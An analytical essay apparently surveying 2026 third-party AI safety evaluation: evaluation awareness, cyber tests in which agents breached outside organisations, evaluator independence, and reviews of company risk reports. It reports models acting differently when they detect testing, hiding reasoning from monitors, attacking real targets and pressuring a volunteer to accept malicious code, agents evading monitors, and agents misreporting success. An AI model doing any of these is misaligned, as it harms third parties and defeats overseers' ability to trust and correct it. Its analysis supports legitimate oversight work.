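Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, becomes a problem if the model then behaves differently. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure how reliably models recognise tests and how easy each test is to recognise. In November, three METR researchers had AI agents examine 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looks fake or a task looks like a honeypot, a temptation planted by the testers. A model with this ability could behave well on alignment tests and still show its full skill on capability tests.

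In one experimental OpenAI training run, evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. It has also risen between models. Apollo found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being in an evaluation in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort, and in 50.6% at Astra's highest effort. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra being aligned.

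*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. The evaluator was probably Apollo, and the model Claude Opus 4.6. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" how models behave when they believe nobody is watching.

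Researchers agree less about how much awareness changes behaviour. Apollo's 2025 study with OpenAI found an effect on covert actions. Similarly, when Anthropic suppressed one internal representation of being in a test, misaligned behaviour increased moderately, according to a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* on LessWrong. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% between their behaviour in the two settings, and another in which awareness that models put into words had little effect. The effect seems to vary widely between models, so evaluators have to measure it for each one.

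A model that suspects it is being tested can also look more dangerous than it is, because it may act carelessly if it thinks nothing is real. The UK institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this influenced its behaviour. If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. But models from other developers have wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before doing damage, so a model that attacks only when it believes it is in a simulation could still cause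 real harm.

More realistic tests can help. The AI Security Institute built coding tasks that models could barely distinguish from ordinary use, and found no sabotage of safety research by three Anthropic models. But it warns that the method might miss a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when it is confident of success.

Evaluation awareness weakens Apollo's theory more than those of the other two organisations. If retraining teaches a model to recognise the test, the developer may stop trying to align it too soon.

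### What training records and internal use could add

METR was somewhat reassured because GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment of misbehaviour were fairly overt, and OpenAI noticed and reported them. METR thought OpenAI would therefore probably also have noticed something worse. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection.

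The reasoning is sensible but hard to prove wrong, because visible misbehaviour counts as a sign that monitoring works and its disappearance may count as a warning. METR acknowledges that testing the finished model cannot settle the matter. Training records might, because an investigator could see when a behaviour declined, what the developer had just changed, and whether evaluation awareness rose at the same time. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* therefore recommends that evaluators analyse a developer's internal incidents and whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment.

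OpenAI's records already contain one pattern that outsiders would want to investigate. OpenAI asked models to follow instructions about how to write their private reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In reasoning of moderate length, GPT-5.5 succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. A model with this much control could more easily hide its intentions from a monitor. Someone testing only the released model could measure this ability, but OpenAI could also see that it grew during reinforcement learning, though the company does not yet know why.

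Internal use provides examples of behaviour in tasks that nobody designed as a test. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and simulated how Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol would have continued them. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as using a password without permission, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%. The difference in flagged misbehaviour remained without the cases where either model showed awareness, so awareness stated in their reasoning does not explain it.

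Some of Astra's apparent improvement may be misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitor missed. According to the system card, the monitor identified misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning, and Astra writes shorter reasoning that is less likely to reveal it. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, gives a weaker reason for doubt. It suggests that OpenAI suppressed particular kinds of misbehaviour without fixing the underlying misalignment, since less serious flags were almost as common as before. OpenAI's published figures do not support that premise, because these flags fell from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%.

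Even complete records would not reveal thoughts the model never wrote down. METR's Frontier Risk Report treated models' inability to reason at length without writing as somewhat reassuring. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough estimate that, without written reasoning, Astra can now do tasks that take people 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models could pass seven minutes by 2028. Astra's estimated range is still far too short for planning a long campaign in secret, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs inside unrelated text. Records also cannot show what a model would do with an opportunity it has never had, such as control over the company's security systems.

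### When the tests cause harm

Evaluators have to let a model attempt a cyberattack to learn whether it can carry one out. In the summer of 2026, agents OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and several other tests also reached organisations that had not agreed to take part.

Anthropic disclosed in July that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests run with the security company Irregular. The models' task was to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional network. BTW Media's *Anthropic says Claude models breached three organisations during cyber tests* reports that the models were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the machines connected. Anthropic found the breaches only after the OpenAI incident prompted it to review more than 141,000 test runs. Two of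 the organisations had not noticed the breaches, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Meta also got onto the internet and compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. Meta's model exploited a weakness in an outside service, according to eWeek. Irregular replied that this was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and that no issues remained open. Several leading developers relied on the same contractor, and neither they nor Irregular made sure that the test machines were offline. If Irregular is right, that failure was a bigger problem than the models' skill.

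The UK institute, by contrast, had connected its tests to the internet on purpose. Between 25 and 28 July it ran a cyber exercise 122 times with seven models, with the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer to approve it, but the volunteer refused. Another agent left messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used what it left. The institute has found no harm from these actions, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

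Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. Nine in 43 is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 misbehaves, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort and the runs influenced one another. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution, though agents sometimes overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed. In its technical report, which Willison quotes on his blog, the institute says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that its targets were real people.

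The AI Security Institute replied that it exists to uncover this kind of behaviour before more capable models are widely available, and that it had itself detected the activity and contained it within about an hour of discovery. But nobody had built a monitor to watch the test as it ran, and the agents had been active for up to three days when a general security alarm caught them. The institute admits that it was too slow to revisit its policy on internet access as models improved. It is now restricting that access, adding live monitoring, checking that tasks have a legitimate solution, and looking through past evaluations for similar behaviour. It also plans to have METR review the incident.

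Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed further cases on the same day as the institute. At the end of August, METR (2026) said that a first scan of its own evaluations had found no agents hacking third parties. In September, its researchers published an assessment of a monitor that can block an agent's individual actions.

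These incidents damage the UK institute's approach most, because the institute depends on companies trusting it with unfiltered models and has to explain to the public why a government test targeted uninvolved people. Its remedies may also make its tests less informative. Restricting a model's internet access limits the harm it can do, but also removes some of the opportunities a real attacker would have and gives the model more clues that it is in a test.

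### Checking tests against real use

Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that evaluation results are still among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. That is probably true, but even the best available evidence could be weak. Evaluators could test how good it is by using it to predict how a model will behave in ordinary use, then checking those predictions.

OpenAI's simulation allows such a check, because it implies about 34 serious flags for Astra in every 54,000 or so similar internal tasks. If Astra's real work produced between 18 and 50, the difference could be chance, but if it produced 150, the simulation would have missed something important. People outside OpenAI should check a sample by other means, since a monitor that misses a behaviour in the simulation would probably miss it in real use too. OpenAI reports that models reason about how they will be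 graded or monitored almost equally often in simulated and real use, which is one encouraging sign.

The July incident allows a different comparison, because the institute later built its simulated test of Astra around attacks like those it had seen. It could run Mythos 5 through the same simulation and check whether the model misbehaves about as often, and in the same ways, as it did on the live internet. If Mythos 5 behaved much better in the simulation, the institute would have reason to distrust Astra's results as well.

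Outsiders have also begun to measure how agents behave in real use. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 sessions in which people used AI coding agents for real work. It found severe cases of agents evading monitors in about 2% of sessions, and of agents misrepresenting their success in about another 2%. If evaluators published predictions for several models before release, studies like this could show whether the models that did worst in tests also behaved worst in real use. Tests that ranked the models correctly but mispredicted how often they misbehave would still help a customer choose between them, but would be much less useful to a regulator deciding whether any of them was safe enough.

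These comparisons work only for behaviour that happens often enough to be counted. An attempt to escape a developer's control might happen once or never, so evaluators would have to test their predictions on lesser behaviour that could lead to it, such as disabling monitors or gaining access without permission. They would then have to argue that a model that rarely does these things is unlikely to attempt something worse. That argument is weakest for a model that misbehaves only when it expects to succeed.

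## Whether evaluators are independent of the companies they assess

Because the tests leave so much uncertain, evaluators have to make judgment calls. METR published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, ranging from 11 hours to more than 270. If it had published only one, few readers could have repeated the measurement, and the rest would have had to trust that METR had not chosen the estimate that suited OpenAI.

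An evaluator can depend on a company for money and access. Its staff may have friends, former colleagues or future employers there, and the company may be able to choose a different evaluator next time. The main threat to METR's independence is its need for access, to Apollo Research's its need for money, and to the UK AI Security Institute's its reliance on companies in another country.

### Money

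METR accepts no compensation for assessing risks. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. This rule probably costs METR a lot of money, since many people at those companies are well paid and worried about AI.

METR gets most of its income from foundations, wealthy individuals and pooled funds. It also receives money from the UK institute and, for technical advice, from the European AI Office. Its first very large gift came through the Audacious Project, which raises money for ambitious charities. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that about $17 million of a $38 million package supported its work. CNBC (2026) reports that in August 2026 METR announced commitments of around $71 million over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. Donors may pay the commitments over several years,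 so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but METR can clearly raise money without the developers.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR replied that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. This answers only part of the criticism, because its ban on such donations, as METR summarises it for donors, covers employees but not investors. A donor who owns shares in one developer could profit from a harsh report on another. METR already names many of its donors, and it could also say which large donors have a stake in a company it assesses.

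METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens", which let it use the companies' models without paying. This is hard to object to when METR is testing the model in question, but it also uses the tokens for its own research and engineering, which makes them more like a gift. With $71 million in commitments, METR could probably afford to pay for that use.

The UK institute funds METR and also plans to have it review the July incident in the institute's cyber tests, which creates a different conflict. METR promises that when it assesses a company, its reports will disclose any conflicts of interest it cannot remove. A review of the institute would need the same disclosure.

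Apollo Research thinks developers should pay for evaluations. According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, because it wants evaluation to develop into an industry like larger, established ones. It refuses payment that depends on the result, as well as separate grants or investments from any organisation it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

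Apollo's other funding includes an early grant from Open Philanthropy, recorded in *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*. When Apollo became a company in 2026, Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and others invested alongside 50Y. Apollo has also received money from the UK AI Security Institute and other donors, and it sells its monitoring product, Watcher.

An evaluator paid a fixed fee still has a financial stake in the result, because the client may not renew the contract. In a hypothetical case where a developer pays $1 million a year and renews 90% of the time after a mild report but only 60% of the time after a harsh one, a harsh report would reduce the evaluator's expected income for the next year by $300,000. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, raised the same worry with CNBC, asking whether an auditor's business will "dry up" if it publishes an unfavourable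 report.

Selling Watcher could further weaken Apollo Research's independence. Apollo plans to sell it first to companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents, and some of those might be developers it evaluates. Its published rules cover grants and investments but do not mention product sales. Apollo could avoid this conflict by refusing to sell Watcher to any developer whose models it assesses, though it would lose some of its most useful customers.

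The UK institute has the least reason to worry about money because taxpayers fund it. But OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for outside research that the institute created. The grant does not pay for the institute's tests and is less than a tenth of its annual budget, but it gives the institute a reason to stay on good terms with a company whose models it tests.

### Anthropic, Accenture and the open letter

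Anthropic's agreement with Accenture raises harder questions about money. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, which Anthropic published on 18 September 2026, announced that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for the work, which it justifies by the work's importance and urgency.

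Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture also earns money by helping other businesses adopt AI. If its subsidiary Faculty found something alarming in Claude, Accenture might lose consulting work as well as the evaluation contract.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". Tom's Guide attributes the letter to a group of evaluators. The letter, as quoted by The Straits Times, sets three minimum conditions. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, the evaluator should not have other significant commercial business with them, and it should accept no payment or reward that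 depends on its findings.

Accenture appears to fail the letter's condition about other business, unless its joint group with Anthropic is too small to count as significant. The direct payment alone does not break the letter's conditions, because they prohibit payment only when it depends on the findings. Apollo's fees are acceptable for the same reason, but selling Watcher to a developer it assesses might not be. Some signatories may benefit from these conditions, since excluding large consulting firms would leave nonprofit evaluators with less competition. That does not make the conditions wrong, and Accenture's conflict would be obvious even without the letter.

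There is still a case for using Accenture. CNBC reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and assessing every leading developer would take many more people than the nonprofits have. Anthropic also thinks Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will be useful. Faculty is therefore a reasonable choice for finding practical faults that Anthropic wants to fix, but a poor one for telling the public whether Anthropic is keeping its promises.

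### Dependence on access

METR refuses company money but still depends on the companies, because they decide what it can see. It openly describes the effects in its Frontier Risk Report, for which it let each company withdraw silently, for any reason, until the company had approved the non-public information METR would publish about it. Readers therefore cannot tell whether another company began the exercise and left. If a company with especially weak monitoring left, the report would make the industry look safer than it was, even if every sentence in it were true.

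METR says that it needs strong working relationships with companies and that this need influenced its judgment. It was relatively reluctant to resist redactions. Companies removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR pointed out a redaction only if it considered the removed material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the core assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety.

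These admissions are good evidence of METR's honesty, because they make its own report look weaker and few readers would have discovered the omissions otherwise. METR also stands by its conclusions and wants clearer standards for what assessors and the public should learn in future.

But the admissions also support the view of critics such as Alfour, who think evaluators moderate what they say to keep their access. A commenter on METR's Substack summary thought METR was doing important work, but concluded that the evaluator "needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

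A careful author would leave out weak and marginal claims about anybody, so METR's omission of them is worrying only if it held unflattering claims to a higher standard than flattering ones, which its account does not rule out. The lack of comparisons between companies is probably more serious. If one company monitored its agents much worse than the other three, a customer or minister who knew this could press it to improve, whereas a finding about the whole industry does not embarrass any particular company.

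The same dependence continued after the report. METR was not paid for its autumn assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 and approved the final text of the summary, but Anthropic had a chance to review and edit the summary. METR disclosed this as well.

Apollo has taken some visible risks with its access. It declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and its head of research publicly criticised OpenAI in December 2026 while an Apollo team was working there. An organisation that cared only about pleasing AI companies would probably have done neither. OpenAI's future agreements with Apollo will show how much such criticism affects Apollo's access.

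The UK institute could not go bankrupt if a company shut it out, but it would have little to test. It also has a reason to avoid embarrassing the White House. TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu* reports that the White House lifted a block on early access to American models in October, and it could restore that block.

### Friends, former colleagues and future employers

Critics also complain that people move too easily between evaluators and the companies they assess. Evaluators reply that experts are scarce, and Fortune (2026) notes that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models. An evaluator that refused to hire anyone from a developer would struggle to find people who know how training runs and internal monitors work.

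People also move from evaluators to AI companies. Mikita Balesni, who was first author on the evaluators' 2024 paper on safety cases for scheming, was working at OpenAI by 2026. An evaluator who hopes for such a job may hesitate to offend a potential employer.

Former employees can be severe critics. Daniel Kokotajlo, who holds the independent seat on Apollo's board, resigned from OpenAI because he had lost confidence that it would build advanced AI responsibly, according to Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*. His past is unlikely to make him lenient towards OpenAI and might bias him against it.

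Apollo bars anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from helping to evaluate it. This excludes people who still own shares in a former employer, but not people who have friends at the company or hope to work there. Evaluation organisations could require staff to wait six months or a year before joining a company they had assessed. The delay would make a job offer less tempting, but it might also discourage good people from becoming evaluators, which would worsen the shortage of experts.

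Hiring from leading developers has helped the UK institute earn the companies' trust, but these recruits could be too ready to believe their former colleagues. The institute could reduce this risk by having someone without such ties check its most reassuring conclusions.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators also need a company's current employees to speak openly with them. In early October 2026, the public learned that OpenAI had fired Balesni and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the incident.

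Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He added that "talking to METR was my job", in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. The three researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety bodies says that he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

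OpenAI gave a different account. Its research leaders said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and said OpenAI had never fired anyone for doing so. Financial Express quotes their statement at length in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

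Both accounts could be partly true. An employee might break a rule about confidential information while talking to METR, and managers might enforce that rule more strictly against someone who had annoyed them. OpenAI has not said publicly what the researchers shared, with whom or when, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company punished a serious leak or used the charge as a pretext.

The effect on other employees depends on what they believe happened. CNBC reports that Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed his description, and he is not a neutral source. Still, an employee who thinks a colleague lost his job over contact with METR, but does not know what he did wrong, cannot tell which conversations are safe. It would be sensible for that employee to say as little as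 possible, even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals.

Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the next month, but its scope was narrower than METR wanted.

### Who chooses the evaluator

Companies usually choose who assesses them. OpenAI selected its four embedded assessors and agreed different terms with each, an arrangement Mother Jones considers incompatible with a truly independent investigation. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying one of the four, Goodfire, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If the sale had gone through, Goodfire would have failed the open letter's condition on ownership.

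A company's choice of evaluator can bias the results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators differ in skill and thoroughness, and their chances of finding a particular flaw are 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%. The chance of finding the flaw is 50% if the evaluator is picked at random, but 30% if the company picks the least thorough one. Over time, evaluators may also notice which of their competitors get the work. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told CNBC that evaluators who depend on developers for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour.

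METR has some protection because it is well known, so a company that dropped it after a harsh report would attract attention. Apollo's specialised knowledge of scheming also makes it hard to replace. A company can refuse to work with the UK institute, but it cannot hire a more lenient British government institute instead.

### Comparing the remedies

Anthropic concedes that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. With pooled funding, developers could pay into a common fund while an independent board decided which evaluators to support. According to a funding plan published by Tech Policy Press, a change is needed because many evaluators are small and therefore vulnerable to becoming financially dependent on the companies they assess.

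The companies could easily afford to pool money for evaluators. Anthropic's planned investment alongside Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, and a tenth of that, $20 million, is more than METR received in all of 2024. But pooled money would not give an evaluator access to a developer's systems. METR has solved most of its funding problem and still depends heavily on developers for access.

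A regulator could do more by deciding who assesses whom. Most proposals in the United States don't go that far. Fathom wants governments to license "independent verification organisations" that would test whether companies meet safety criteria. The idea is central to the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026. California's governor signed two related bills in September, one of which creates a state registry of AI auditors. OpenAI and Anthropic supported both.

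A licence can keep out incompetent evaluators, and a government could revoke the licence of one that approved everything. But Fathom describes its scheme as a marketplace, and if developers can choose freely among licence holders, they can still look for the most lenient. A regulator that assigned evaluators at random would raise the chance of detection in the example above from 30% to 50%. The regulator would have to choose among those with the right skills, because a biology specialist might be useless for examining a training run. Developers would also object to opening their systems to an organisation they had not vetted.

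Insurers might provide another check. Fortune argues that trusted outside verification would let companies insure frontier AI risks, which is difficult today. An insurer that had to pay for an accident would have reason to choose an accurate evaluator over a lenient one. This could work for data breaches, but much less well for a catastrophe too large for any insurer to cover.

Published conflict-of-interest rules are cheaper and need no new law. METR and Apollo already have them, and readers can use them to spot possible conflicts, such as those involving Watcher's potential customers. But disclosing that an evaluator depends on a company for access does little to reduce that dependence.

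Protecting employees who talk to evaluators would help evaluators get information that only employees have. In 2024, 13 current and former AI workers asked companies not to retaliate against people who raise safety concerns, to support anonymous reporting to the public and regulators, to allow open criticism, and to drop agreements that stop employees from speaking out. Companies could extend these protections to conversations with evaluators. They would have to give staff written guidance on what can be discussed, allow private interviews, and let someone outside management review any dismissal connected with an evaluator. Such a reviewer could have examined OpenAI's evidence against the three researchers without publishing it.

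| Remedy | What it would improve most | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled or public funding | Evaluators would not need fees from the company they assess | The company could still refuse access |
| Assignment by a regulator | The company could not pick a lenient evaluator | The regulator might lack expertise or face political pressure |
| Published conflict rules | Readers could judge an evaluator's financial ties | Friendships, job hopes and dependence on access |
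| Protected contact with staff | Employees could report problems with less fear | Employees may not know about the most serious problems |

Assignment and protected contact would probably help METR most, because its main weakness is access. The law would also have to require companies to give the assigned evaluator access. Apollo would benefit more from pooled funding. A legal right to test models would help the UK institute with companies but could not settle a dispute with the White House.

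### How to tell whether dependence has changed a finding

Evaluators have published findings that companies cannot have welcomed. METR concluded that agents inside leading developers plausibly could have started small rogue deployments, and Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4. Both continued to work with the companies afterwards. This is fairly strong evidence that dependence on companies does not force evaluators to declare everything safe. It is weaker evidence against subtler effects, because the public cannot see what an evaluator decided to leave out.

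If an evaluator kept every draft of a report, an outside reviewer could examine what changed after the company commented. Many of the changes would probably favour the company even in an honest process, since companies are quicker to notice errors that make them look bad. The reviewer would therefore need to check whether each change made the report more accurate. A well-supported criticism that disappeared or became vaguer without a good reason would be evidence of undue influence.

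Another test would be to give the same evidence to two teams, one that depends on the company for future work and one that does not. Suppose the teams separately rate the seriousness of 20 problems and never give the same rating. If the dependent team gave the milder rating for 15 of the 20, chance alone would produce a count of 15 or more only about 2% of the time. A count of 12 would mean little, since chance would produce 12 or more about 25% of the time. Hiding the company's name from both teams would help to distinguish the effect of dependence from ordinary differences in strictness.

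Outsiders could also track what happens to evaluators who write harsh reports. If they regularly lost contracts or received narrower access while evaluators who wrote milder reports did not, others would have good reason to soften their findings. There are too few cases so far to establish a pattern.

With the companies' permission, a reviewer could check whether METR's dependence on them affects what it publishes by comparing its private reports to them with the public Frontier Risk Report. If the most serious private criticisms also appear in the public report, METR's concern for good relations probably affected little beyond the details. If a serious criticism of one company appears only as a mild remark about the industry, or is missing, that would be direct evidence that dependence changed what the public learned.

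## Whether findings change what companies and governments do

A finding that remains after a company's edits still has to change someone's decision. An evaluator deserves credit for a decision only if the company or government acted on the finding and would not otherwise have done the same thing at about the same time. The second condition is much harder to establish, because developers test their own models, hear from many outsiders and seldom explain how they reached a decision.

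### Repairs

Influence is easiest to look for where evaluators find specific flaws. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes how the institute and CAISI find weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems and help to repair them. The companies gave the institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

The UK AI Security Institute leaves it to the companies to describe what they fixed. OpenAI has credited the two institutes with concrete improvements. It may gain some good publicity from this, but a company is unlikely to invent weaknesses in its own products, so some fixes probably did follow.

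A company would usually repair a serious vulnerability no matter who found it, since an attacker might find it next, so the outside tester mainly contributes the discovery. The best evidence on this comes from the attacks on monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI, because METR describes the vulnerabilities as novel. If they were new to the companies, internal staff had missed them and might have kept missing them for months. To claim credit for the repair as well, a tester would have to attack the system again afterwards.

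METR's review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests left a clearer record than most, because METR published its recommendations along with OpenAI's follow-up. When evaluators don't publish both, readers tend to hear only about the advice a company followed.

### Arguments about risk

When METR reviews a risk report, it can challenge a company's reasons for believing that its models are safe enough to use. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field, because it could not do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, found that this evidence did not adequately support the conclusion.

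One objection was that the survey's lowest answer covered too wide a range. The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it, and the lowest answer available was a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who thought the chance was 40% would therefore have given the same answers as 16 who thought it was 0.1%. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people write any percentage.

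The wording may also have encouraged low answers. Anthropic told staff that the survey would help it decide whether a higher safety level applied, and the key table was about capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Anthropic contacted the five people who initially chose something other than the lowest answer, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of these exchanges. It also doubted that people can judge how much AI helps them, based on its experience running trials with software developers.

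Two other objections would apply even if the survey had been perfect. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for other sciences, but didn't argue that AI would automate AI research before fields such as dangerous biology. It also considered only full automation, though progress might speed up enough to create the same danger if AI systems ran all the experiments while people still chose the direction.

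METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. Because the model had already been public for months, the review came too late to affect its release.

METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. On 27 April it delivered two final versions, one reviewing the report as it stood and one allowing for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. The main correction concerned the survey. Anthropic had counted one of the five employees among those who thought the model fell short, but that person had never directly answered the question. In the updated version, METR dropped this objection and a minor one. It kept its other significant objections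 and recommended that readers use the original version.

METR probably deserves the credit for this correction. Readers of the public report could not have found the error, because Anthropic mentioned the missing answer only in correspondence with METR. But the corrected argument still relied mainly on a weak survey. Anthropic also seems willing to change its documents during a review. METR had written two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report that March. The first covered a version dated 11 February, and the second, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered a revised version that METR received on 3 March.

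Anthropic appears to have made a larger change by August. Its *Risk Report* (2026) included an updated threshold for automated AI research, which Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to produce two years of progress in one. This threshold covers acceleration without full automation, which METR had said the February argument missed. Anthropic also gave METR data that autumn on algorithmic efficiency and on spending on AI agents. In May, METR had recommended tracking similar data. The order of events suggests that METR had some influence, though Anthropic may have reached the same view on its own as its models took over more of the work.

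METR reviewed two parts of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined a long argument that includes Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but didn't change any conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi sums up that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

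METR's May review had combined the same two judgments, and together they put little pressure on a company. Anthropic can keep using the model, since METR agrees that the risk is low, and promise a better argument next time. That is reasonable while other evidence shows that the models are not very dangerous, but it would be a bad habit to keep once the conclusion that the risk is low depends mainly on the company's argument.

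Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of the August report but had not used it, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### A disputed threshold

In August, Anthropic said that its models had not reached its early warning threshold for acceleration. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. Rodriguez reports that, by the time it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development.

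METR gave its reasons in a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, it studied internal data and conducted about 15 interviews. Its main estimate, which thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. According to Rodriguez, METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

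If the pace of progress doubles and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress roughly 1.8 times as fast, just short of the line of two years' progress in one. With METR's lower figure of 1.3 for the overall speedup, AI alone would give 1.24, and with the upper figure of 3 it would give 2.6. METR and Anthropic could therefore look at the same data and disagree in good faith. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought, from reading the report and Anthropic's policy, that the company had already crossed the line.

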